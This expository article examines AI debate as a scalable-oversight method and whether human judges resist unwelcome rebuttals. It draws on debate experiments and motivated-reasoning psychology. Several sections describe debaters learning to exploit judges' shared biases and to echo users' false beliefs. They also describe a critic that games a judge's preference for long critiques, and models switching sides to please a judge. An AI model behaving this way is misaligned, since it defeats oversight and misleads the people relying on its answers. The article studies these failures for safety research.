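# Whether human judges in AI debate accept the better rebuttal when they are motivated to resist it

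## What AI debate asks of a human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

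A common way to train an AI system is to have people rate its answers and adjust the system to produce more of what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one, this training rewards answers that merely look right. Debate is meant to address this problem by adding an opponent who is rewarded for pointing out what is wrong with an answer.

### The protocol

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example by choosing the debater who made the most useful true statement.

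Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, he wins. The judge changes sides twice in four short statements, and reaches the right answer only by taking each new reply into account. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything one might say about Alaska and Bali, and the hope is that strong debaters will pick the line that decides the question.

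The verdict is also the training signal. The game is zero-sum, so if the judge picks Alice with probability *p*, Bob wins with probability 1 − *p*. Each debater tries to maximize its chance of winning, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, makes winning moves more likely in future debates. Both debaters can be copies of the same model, which improves by playing against itself. Because human time is expensive, the designers expect to train another model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. That model learns from the verdicts people actually give, including mistaken ones. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, without a debate.

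### Why the judge may know less than the debaters

A judge who cannot find the answer can still follow the argument to a point that he or she can check. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. The judge cannot count them. Alice must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts do not add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong too. Bob names a faulty half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of a million numbers shrinks to one in about twenty steps.

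Irving and colleagues give this a mathematical form. They replace the human judge with a procedure *H*, which runs in a reasonable time and returns 1 or 0. In a debate of two moves about a question *q*, Alice wins if she can find a statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* Bob might make. Longer debates can settle harder questions. If both sides play perfectly, a debate of moderate length can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to get that far. In a small experiment, they used as the judge an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one each committed to a digit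 and then took turns choosing the pixels, the classifier picked the honest program's digit 88.9% of the time.

All of this depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim is true, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and training will push both towards honesty. "AI safety via debate" treats whether the claim is true in a given setting as an empirical question. The answer depends partly on the judge, because even a logically complete refutation gains the debater nothing unless the judge accepts it. Unlike the procedure *H*, a human judge often has an opinion about *q* before the debate starts.

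### When the judge already believes the falsehood

Irving and colleagues' first reason to worry about debate is belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether it fits one's prior beliefs instead of whether it is valid. They ask whether Bob has any argument that would work if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes.

The format of debate makes the difficulty worse, because a debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Suppose the question is whether a household remedy cures colds, and the judge has trusted the remedy for years. Bob answers that most colds clear up within a week or two anyway. Alice knows this too and has no interest in disputing it, so the debate moves on to other points. The judge has never accepted that colds clear up without the remedy, so Bob's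 rebuttal seems to rest on an unsupported claim.

The mathematical result suggests to them that, above some threshold of judging ability, debate is limited mainly by the debaters. They do not claim that people are above this threshold, and they list several remedies in case people are not. They also expect well-trained debaters to learn to influence the judge's belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. Elsewhere they note that a reader could trust debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment.

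Belief bias does not require that the judge wants the belief to be true. A judge who has some stake in the answer brings in further problems, for which psychologists have their own terms:

- Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion that one wants, rather than the one that the evidence best supports.
- Belief persistence is the survival of all or part of a belief after its grounds have been refuted.
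- A backfire effect is a refutation that leaves people believing the refuted claim more strongly than before.

These motives compete with what psychologists call an accuracy motive, the wish to reach the right answer, whichever it is. Debate requires a judge whose accuracy motive is stronger than the others.

### The case for testing debate on people

A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that studying machines could not settle such questions. In their view, a judge who is biased but willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias could still produce unbiased debates. A judge with too much confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks) might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it is wrong. Debaters would learn through training to exploit this weakness, because that would be the best strategy against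 such a judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work for judges above some level of ability and fail below it, though they called this only an intuition.

They proposed running debates with people in all three roles, two experts as debaters and a third person as judge, because the AI systems of 2019 could not hold a real debate in ordinary language. This would be a social science experiment that needed no machine learning. The experimenters would have to know the true answer, the false answer would have to be plausible, and the judge would have to be able to check at least a few facts.

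One of Irving and Askell's suggestions bears directly on judges who resist. An earlier study had sent employers résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded White or African American, and the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell asked whether a few steps of debate would persuade some judges not to discriminate in this way. They also recognized that such experiments are hard to design, because people often disagree about the right answer on subjects where bias interferes with judgment, which leaves the experimenter with no agreed truth to score the verdicts against.

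Their informal trials showed that a debate can go wrong without any bias. In a debate on theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the layperson picked the liar as a result. They let judges ask questions in a second debate, on another topic, and every judge identified the truthful side.

### Consultancy, and judges with no stake in the answer

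Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer. That answer is right half the time, and the judge does not know whether it is right in a given case. The judge can question the adviser, but no opponent contradicts false claims or produces the evidence the adviser leaves out.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made this comparison with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions concerned short science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debater could show the judge brief quotations, which the software certified as genuine. One debater had the true answer to defend, and is the "honest debater" in what follows; the "dishonest debater" had the false one. (The 2018 proposal forces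 nobody to lie, but an experiment has to fix the sides in order to measure anything.)

After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge had prolonged the debate. A judge who prolonged it twice would score about −0.25 after ending with 90% on the right answer, and about −3.4 after ending with 90% on the wrong one. Under this rule, a judge's expected score was highest when they reported what they really thought, and a leaderboard ranked judges by score. The design therefore gave judges a motive to be accurate and no competing motive.

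Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. The AI debaters quoted much less of the story and often repeated themselves.

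*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result with AI debaters. The study used the same kind of questions and a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote sixteen versions of each argument. A second model then picked the most persuasive version. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, against 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In tests with AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is encouraging for the central claim, since it suggests that skilful argument helps the truth more than it helps a falsehood, at least when the debaters can prove what the text says.

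Khan and colleagues then reviewed every wrong verdict by a human judge and noted one or more causes for each. In debate, most wrong verdicts came from poor performance by the honest debater, who chose quotations badly in 67% of them and failed to answer the opponent's arguments properly in 26%. Judges misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25%, and relied on a mistaken intuition or prior belief in only 5%.

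The judges had little reason to favor either answer, because the stories were fiction that they had not read, so that last figure is weak evidence that prior beliefs hardly matter. In Michael and colleagues' own study, judges began 91% of debates with a probability between 45% and 55% on each answer. Even so, in 29% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the dishonest debater had played to one of the judge's false intuitions. That is only about seven debates, and the two teams may have defined the category differently, so little can be concluded from the gap between 5% and 29%. Michael and colleagues list the absence of strong prior views among their study's limitations, and say debate might work differently on political and ethical questions. Later experiments used judges who did hold contrary beliefs.

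Two papers from 2026 used a language model as the judge, so they do not answer the question about human judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested programming and logic tasks and found that debate helped a weaker AI judge more than consultancy did in three of five model pairings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained the debaters by reinforcement learning and found that debate reduced reward hacking, where a system learns to win the judge's approval without giving better answers.

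## What a resistant judge does to the outcome of a debate

Debate relies on the judge moving towards the better argument, and far enough to reach the right verdict. This is easiest to state exactly in odds. A judge who thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being right gives it odds of 1 to 4, because 20% is a quarter of the 80% chance that it is wrong.

The strength of an argument is the factor by which it should change those odds. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer it supports is true, divided by its probability if that answer is false. In the household remedy example, the honest debater argues that the remedy does not cure colds and describes a trial in which people who took it recovered no sooner than anyone else. If that result is ten times as probable for a useless remedy as for a working one, the argument has strength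 10. The dishonest debater cites a survey of satisfied customers, which has strength 2 in favor of the remedy.

For a judge who weighs everything fairly,

final odds on the truth = prior odds × *h* / *d*,

where *h* is the strength of the honest argument and *d* the strength of the dishonest one. The honest side wins if the final odds are better than 1 to 1. A judge who starts at 20% ends with odds of ¼ × 10 / 2, or 1.25 to 1. That is about 56%, and the honest side wins. It would have lost with an argument weaker than 8, since *h* has to exceed *d* multiplied by the odds against the truth.

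Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this rule in one of their mathematical models of debate. They write it with logarithms, so the judge adds the prior and the arguments instead of multiplying them. In this model, each debater's best strategy is to present the strongest arguments for its side. The judge treats the arguments as independent and ignores the fact that the debaters chose them to win.

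The rule and the additions to it below are an illustration. Few real arguments have a measurable strength, and several points in a debate often rest on the same evidence.

### Resistance, backfire and a strong prior

A resistant judge gives an unwelcome argument, one that goes against what the judge believes or wants to believe, less weight than it deserves. A simple way to represent this is to raise the strength of unwelcome arguments to a power *r*. For a judge who believes the falsehood, the honest argument is the unwelcome one, so

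final odds on the truth = prior odds × *h*ʳ / *d*.

The judge is fair if the exponent *r* is 1 and ignores unwelcome arguments if it is 0. Values in between represent resistance, and negative values represent backfire, where an argument moves the judge away from the conclusion it supports. We need experiments to find out which value, if any, fits real people.

With an exponent of 0.5, the honest side's argument of strength 10 counts as only about 3.2. The judge ends up about 28% confident in the honest side, which loses a debate it would have won before a fair judge. To win, it would need an argument stronger than 64, the square of the dishonest argument's strength of 8. With an exponent of −0.2, the judge ends up about 7% confident in the honest side, compared with 11% after hearing the dishonest argument alone.

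A judge can be hard to convince without being resistant. Someone who weighs everything fairly but starts with odds of 1 to 32 on the truth, about 3%, also needs an argument stronger than 64. The table compares the four judges when the dishonest argument has strength 2.

| Judge | Prior belief in the truth | Final belief if *h* = 10 | Final belief if *h* = 100 | *h* needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
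| Fair | 20% | 56% | 93% | over 8 |
| Fair, with a strong prior | 3% | 14% | 61% | over 64 |
| Resistant (*r* = 0.5) | 20% | 28% | 56% | over 64 |
| Backfiring (*r* = −0.2) | 20% | 7% | 5% | none is enough |

An experimenter has to vary the strength of the argument to tell a resistant judge from a fair one who started out strongly doubting its conclusion, because both can give the same verdict on a single argument. When *h* rises from 10 to 100, both fair judges' odds rise tenfold, but the resistant judge's odds rise only about threefold.

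The difference between a strong prior and resistance matters most in long debates. Suppose that in every round the honest debater makes a new argument of strength 3 and the dishonest debater makes one of strength 2. A fair judge's odds on the truth grow by half each round, so a judge who started at 20% favors the honest side after the fourth. A stronger prior against the truth only delays this. The judge with an exponent of 0.5 counts each honest argument as about 1.7, which is less than 2, so the odds shrink each round. After four rounds this judge has fallen from 20% to about 12%, although the honest debater made the better argument every time, and more rounds would lower the figure further.

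Resistance can also protect a judge who starts out right. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer an 80% probability, and the dishonest debater has the better arguments, with strength 20 against 2. A fair judge ends at about 29% and makes a harmful switch, from the right answer to the wrong one. A resistant judge, who finds the dishonest argument unwelcome, ends at about 64% and keeps the right answer. Resistance therefore does not always make a judge less accurate. But the more a judge resists, the more the verdict depends on the judge's initial view and the less it depends on the debate. This is a drawback because debate is meant for questions that people cannot answer on their own.

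### Biased judges in the theory of debate

Kovařík and Carey study a simplified game in which debaters can only reveal true facts about the world, one at a time, to a judge with limited patience. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal, the best play on both sides leads to the truth, because the honest side can reveal everything relevant. With one fact more, the result can be as wrong as possible. They describe several ways in which this game fails:

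- A question can be unfair, in that one side has a more complicated case to make. To show that every part of a machine works, the honest debater must go through all the parts, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.
- A debate can be unstable. Each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, and the judge may be very confident after every reversal.
- A misleading point can take so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression, which may be wrong.

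They constructed these as worst cases, but note in a footnote that such behaviour might become the norm with a biased judge. They propose modelling that judge as someone who starts with a prior that differs from the true distribution of possible worlds, then updates on the evidence in the ordinary way. They leave the consequences to future research, though they write in their conclusion that some questions reward debaters for, among other things, exploiting the judge's biases.

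A judge of this kind resembles the fair judge with a strong prior more than the resistant one. The two can overlap, however, because a prior includes beliefs about what evidence means. A judge who is sure that drug companies fake their trials will give the trial little weight, even if he doesn't care whether the remedy works. To an observer, this distrust may look the same as motivated reasoning. Either way, the effect resembles that of an unfair question. With an exponent of 0.5, the honest debater needs twice as many arguments of any given strength.

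### Two requirements for training

Since training rewards wins, what matters is how often each side wins. Suppose that a judge who ends at 28% picks the honest side in 28% of such debates. For training to favour honesty, two things then have to be true:

- **Responsiveness:** a better honest argument raises the honest side's chance of winning.
- **Honest advantage:** the honest side wins more often than not.

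Irving and colleagues describe what an experiment could establish in terms of a strict honest advantage, in which the honest debater wins against any liar. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play optimally would become honest.

A resistant judge still responds to better arguments as long as the exponent is above zero. When the honest argument improves from strength 10 to strength 40, its chance of winning rises from 28% to 44%, so the honest side still loses more often than it wins. An experiment that measured only whether judges move in the right direction would give an encouraging result, even though training with these judges would reward the falsehood.

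A little resistance can reverse a close debate. If the honest argument has strength 10, the honest side keeps its advantage only when the exponent is above about 0.9, but at strength 100 an exponent of 0.46 is enough. The harm from resistance therefore depends on how much better the honest arguments are, and strong AI debaters might have a large margin on some questions and hardly any on others.

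When the judge starts out believing the falsehood, backfire eliminates both responsiveness and honest advantage. Improving the argument from 10 to 40 lowers the honest side's chance from about 7% to under 6%, and no argument can give that side a better chance than the 11% it would have had by staying silent.

### What a debater learns

With the fair judge in the example, a debater wins more often by defending the truth than by attacking it, and even more often if it finds better evidence.

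With a resistant judge, the outcome depends on who chooses the sides. If the researchers assign them, the honest debater learns to argue better, because every improvement wins a few more debates. If the debaters choose for themselves, a debater wins 72% of the time by defending what the judge already believes and 28% of the time by telling the truth, so it learns to open with the judge's belief. Its opponent, often a copy of the same model, learns to do the same. Neither then defends the true answer or practises the arguments for it that might have been strong enough to win. The finished system would repeat users' mistaken beliefs back to them.

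When refutations backfire on a judge, even an honest debater with an assigned side learns to leave out the evidence that the judge most needs, because that is its best tactic. The debater learns nothing about evidence from a judge with an exponent of zero, since the verdict stays the same whatever the honest side presents.

Some evidence suggests that language models lean towards the judge's view even without such training. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their opinions on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. Each model then read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it, and chose a side to defend. The models often abandoned their own position for the one that suited the judge, but rarely did so without the description. However, they were more persuasive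 when they argued for the position they had originally favoured. This is some evidence that honesty helps a debater persuade, if a model's stated opinion is a fair guide to what it believes.

The judge in these debates was a language model instructed to be objective. It tended to pick the same answer to a question regardless of which models were arguing, and did so in 84.5% of the verdicts when both debaters spoke at once. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Some answers may also be easier to defend.

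Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an additional experiment in which the true answers were used to train a critic that had to convince the judge. The critic learned, but slowly, and the researchers thought the judge might be too "noisy and stubborn". This fits the idea that a stubborn judge gives a weak signal. This judge, too, was a language model.

### Errors that judges share

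Noise and stubbornness in judges affect training differently. Suppose tired judges decide 40% of debates effectively at random and get the rest right. The honest side still wins 80% of the time, so honesty remains the better strategy, though training takes longer. Irving and colleagues note that a model fitted to human answers can remove unsystematic errors but cannot otherwise improve on its data. A model that predicts verdicts should likewise average out the random decisions but reproduce a prejudice that most judges share.

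Adding judges likewise helps against independent errors but not against a shared false belief. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. If they all hold the same false belief and each picks the honest side only 28% of the time, the majority is almost always wrong. Resistance does less harm when judges disagree to begin with. Suppose half of them start at 20% and half at 80%, all with an exponent of 0.5, and the arguments have strengths 10 and 2. The honest side then wins about 62% of the debates, because the judges who were right to begin with rarely switch sides. A misconception that nearly everyone holds is therefore more harmful to debate than divided opinion, provided that the debaters cannot tell which kind of judge they are facing.

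Studies of AI judges show how little extra votes can do about shared errors:

- *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.
- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave most members of a panel the same false belief. Majority voting preserved the error, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.
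- The judges that Elasky and colleagues used erred mostly in one direction. In 14 of 20 conditions, at least 70% of the errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer.

Human judges may be more varied than copies of a few models, so these figures don't transfer directly.

Training makes a shared error worse, because debaters look for it. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered fairly widely. When a lying program chose pixels to win, the successful lies were concentrated on two digits, 8 and 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this, since debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest program therefore could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

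The DeepMind researchers saw something similar in preliminary runs. Their judge tended to favour long critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was wrong. During training, they sampled the judge eight times per debate and averaged the votes, which reduces random variation but cannot remove a preference shared by all eight samples. They controlled the problem with a word limit on critiques.

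*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the same danger for human judges. Asking more people can average out random error, but if people are systematically wrong about a question, the debate has to reach its answer through other questions. The post also warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not reassuring, because trained debaters may put very different ones to the judge. People who are wrong about only 1% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of the questions in a debate if the debaters have learned to steer towards that 1%. UK AISI considers rules that would tolerate a limited share of such errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what must be shown before relying on debate, counts good human input among the hardest parts of the argument.

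## How people resist an unwelcome argument

The odds model uses a single exponent to represent all the ways a resistant judge discounts an unwelcome argument. Psychologists have broken this discounting into steps. Someone may notice that the argument threatens a belief, scrutinise it harder than a welcome one, think of counterarguments, doubt its source, give it less weight and finally report a view. The steps overlap, and most experiments observe only one or two.

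Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed the theory that much of this work builds on. She distinguished the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and argued that both influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference people use. People who want to believe that they will do well at university may remember more of their past successes than their failures, and then work out why their personality suits academic life. They might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to, but they do not notice that they have searched selectively, so their conclusion seems objective to them.

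Kunda also argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. When they face a strong case and can find no reply, they often accept it. An honest debater who answers every objection should therefore win over even a reluctant judge, though this limit may restrain a judge less than it restrained most of the people in the studies Kunda reviewed. Someone reasoning alone has to find a justification, whereas in a debate the dishonest debater's job is to supply one.

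### Noticing the threat and looking harder

People may notice a threat without deliberate thought. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, argue that political names and topics arouse feelings before people recall any facts about them. On this account, people feel their liking or dislike of Hillary Clinton before they remember that she was a senator, and the feeling then influences their reasoning. Taber and Lodge take this first step from earlier research, and their own experiments begin with the next step, closer scrutiny.

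The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) used a fake medical test to show that people scrutinize unwelcome conclusions more closely. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts that they told subjects the test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each subject put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some had been told that a change would mean they had the deficiency, and others that it would mean they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Subjects for whom this was bad news waited longer before they accepted the result and were more likely to repeat the test. They also rated the test as less accurate and mentioned more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

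Taber and Lodge measured how closely students scrutinize political arguments in two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants. Each student read four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from interest groups and party platforms and were edited to similar length and difficulty. The researchers urged students to set their feelings aside and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students. They also secretly timed the students' reading by computer.

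On average, students spent only a second or two longer on the arguments they disagreed with, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was four to seven seconds, or 25 to 50% more time, among students who knew a lot about politics or held strong attitudes. These students also rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. The least knowledgeable students and those with weak attitudes showed little or no such bias in their ratings. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments that conflict with their prior beliefs.

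In another part of the same experiments, the students could choose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, each labelled with its source. Knowledgeable students took 70 to 75% of theirs from groups on their own side. Debate largely prevents this form of resistance because the judge has to hear both debaters. Judges may still avoid some opposing arguments when they can decide when to stop the debate, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues.

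### Thinking of counterarguments

To find out what students did with the extra time, Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to write down their thoughts about four of the arguments. The students made about 2.5 comments per argument. They commented far more on unwelcome arguments than on welcome ones, and nearly all of their comments on the unwelcome ones were hostile. Some students raised new facts or questioned the evidence, while others wrote only that they disliked the argument. Students with more political knowledge wrote more comments, and their comments were more one-sided.

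This pattern fits Kunda's theory, since people who know more can more easily construct a justification. If knowledge and skill mainly help people defend what they already believe, choosing more capable debate judges could make verdicts worse.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people use their reasoning skills to defend what their group believes. The researchers argue that one citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on gun policy, but a citizen who disagrees with friends and colleagues may lose their trust. People can therefore benefit from believing what their group believes, and those who reason well can use that skill to find supporting evidence. The researchers expect this only when people's answers to a factual question have come to signal which group they belong to, which they consider rare. For example,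 Americans do not divide politically over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

The study gave 1,111 American adults a table of numbers to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The correct method is to compare proportions. About 25% of the patients who used the cream got worse, against 16% of those who did not, so the data count against the cream. Many people instead see the large number 223 and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had gone up or down. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

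People with higher numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, did much better on the skin cream problem. Answers to the gun ban problem followed political outlook, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was larger among the more numerate. Kahan and Peters repeated the study in 2017 with a new sample and got the same result.

Other researchers have had less success:

- *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical article, lists four studies published between 2020 and 2022 that did not find effects of this kind, and the article calls the science "hardly settled". One of the four is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance.
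- *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a test with 1,114 people and tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans were about equally accurate on every topic.
- *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024) used tables about immigration policy with 746 people, considerably fewer than planned. The researchers say that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but they found no greater polarization among highly numerate people, which was the distinctive part of the original result.

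The most informative test is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used five contentious issues and a large random sample representing the American population. People read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, but more numerate people were more accurate whether or not it did. Politics therefore seems to affect how people read evidence, at least on some issues, though the claim that skill makes this worse looks doubtful. This suggests that more capable debate judges would do better even with unwelcome evidence.

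### Doubting the source and giving the argument less weight

A person who cannot answer an argument can still distrust whoever made it. *Evidence for Heuristic Evidence Weighting in Real-World Beliefs* describes earlier laboratory research in which people learned from several sources that contradicted each other. When at least one source agreed closely with what a learner already believed, the learner strongly discounted the others and changed their beliefs very little. In a debate, a judge who favours one of the two answers always has a debater who agrees with them. If judges behave like these learners, that debater's presence alone could lead them to discount the other debater's evidence.

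Distrust rarely goes as far as ignoring the evidence. In an experiment by Sherman and Kunda, which Kunda describes, people read about a study that linked caffeine to the progress of a serious disease. Some read that caffeine sped the disease up, which was unwelcome to heavy coffee drinkers, and others that it slowed the disease down, which was unwelcome to people who drank little. Readers who had reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study, rated its methods as less sound, and thought less of the institutions behind it. They still recognised that some parts of the method were stronger than others, but they rated the strong parts lower than other readers did. In the odds model, such a reader has an exponent between 0 and 1.

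The best-known experiment on discounting is in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students saw only the result at first, then read about the method, critics' comments and the researchers' replies. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher in quality than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

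Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people, whom they had tested in 2014. The gap in quality ratings was 3.2 points for supporters and 2.8 points in the opposite direction for opponents. Both teams also asked people how much each study had changed their view of capital punishment. Positive numbers in the table are reported shifts in favour of it.

| Group and study | 1979, result only | 1979, after criticism | 2014, result only | 2014, after criticism |
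|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, study finding deterrence | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| Supporters, study finding none | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Opponents, study finding deterrence | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.44 | −1.13 |
| Opponents, study finding none | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.65 | −1.93 |

In the 1979 study, students who had seen only a result all reported moving in the direction it pointed. Once they had read criticism of the study, both groups reported moving towards their own side, whichever side the study supported. They also read replies to the critics, but these did not prevent the shift. Kunda takes this as support for her theory that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it. If she is right, this is a problem for debate, because the judge will hear a criticism of every important argument and could use it to reject the unwelcome ones.

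The newer figures weaken this explanation. In 2014, people reported that their views had barely moved towards an unwelcome result even before they had read any criticism. Perhaps they thought of their own objections or had already heard the usual ones. When asked how their views had changed, they may also have restated which side they were on.

### Reporting a change of mind

Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence drives people's attitudes further apart. But they asked people how their attitudes had changed instead of measuring those attitudes before and after. Someone whose opinion has not changed may still sincerely say that the evidence strengthened it.

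Polarization usually disappears when researchers measure people's attitudes before and after they examine mixed evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in people's own reports of how their attitudes toward capital punishment had changed. Guess and Coppock write that no replication using before-and-after measurements has found it. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao found that real polarization occurs, but infrequently.

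Taber and Lodge are a partial exception. They measured attitudes directly, with six questions before students rated the arguments and six after, and tested whether those who began further from the middle had moved further still. Among the most politically knowledgeable third, attitudes on affirmative action became about 27% more extreme. Students who rated the arguments more even-handedly did not polarize. This is better evidence than people's own reports, but the subgroups contained only about 40 students each, and some of the differences met only a loose standard of statistical significance.

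Guess and Coppock point out that the 1979 design also lacked a control group. All 48 students read both studies, so nobody could tell what effect each study had on its own. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied which evidence people received, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

Mixed evidence is also a poor test of stubbornness, because a fair reader has little reason to change their mind when two studies of similar quality contradict each other. In *Do Beliefs Yield to Evidence?* (2019), the psychologist Stephanie Anglin gave people studies that all supported the same conclusion, and they changed their beliefs. She was so surprised that she checked for a coding error, according to HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025). She and three former students have since found the same result in studies on capital punishment,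 gun control and video games. In many cases, the change lasted until at least the next day.

A training debate resembles Anglin's studies only when the honest side has much better evidence. If a skilled dishonest debater makes the evidence look evenly balanced, the judge is in a situation closer to the Stanford students', and even a fair judge would mostly keep their original view.

Judges might also change their minds and not admit it. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people learned that they would have to justify their judgments to others. This made them less biased if they learned it before they saw the information, but made no difference if they learned it between seeing the information and giving their judgment. This suggests that the biases Tetlock studied arose while people took in the information, not when they decided what to report. Most of these people had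 no preferred answer, so a judge with a stake might still behave differently.

### Motive or prior belief

The evidence so far shows that people treat unwelcome arguments more harshly, but not that they do so because the arguments are unwelcome. Most people who want a claim to be true also believe it, and belief alone can change how someone assesses an argument.

Suppose two fair judges read a study that finds a household remedy useless. The believer is 90% sure that the remedy works, and the sceptic is 90% sure that it does not. Before reading the study, they agree that it has a 70% chance of being sound, that a sound study is right 90% of the time, and that an unsound study is right half the time.

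The believer thinks a sound study had only an 18% chance of finding the remedy useless (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), while an unsound one had a 50% chance. The finding therefore counts against the study, and the believer now gives it a 46% chance of being sound. The sceptic thinks a sound study had an 82% chance of producing the finding, and so raises the chance that the study is sound to 79%. Although neither judge has any stake in the remedy, they now disagree widely about the quality of the same study, much as the students in 1979 did. Each has also multiplied the odds that the remedy is useless by about 3.5, which takes the believer from 10% to 28% and the sceptic from 90% to 97%.

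People can think poorly of an argument and still give it full weight. Extra scrutiny doesn't prove that they are motivated to resist it either, because it makes sense to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

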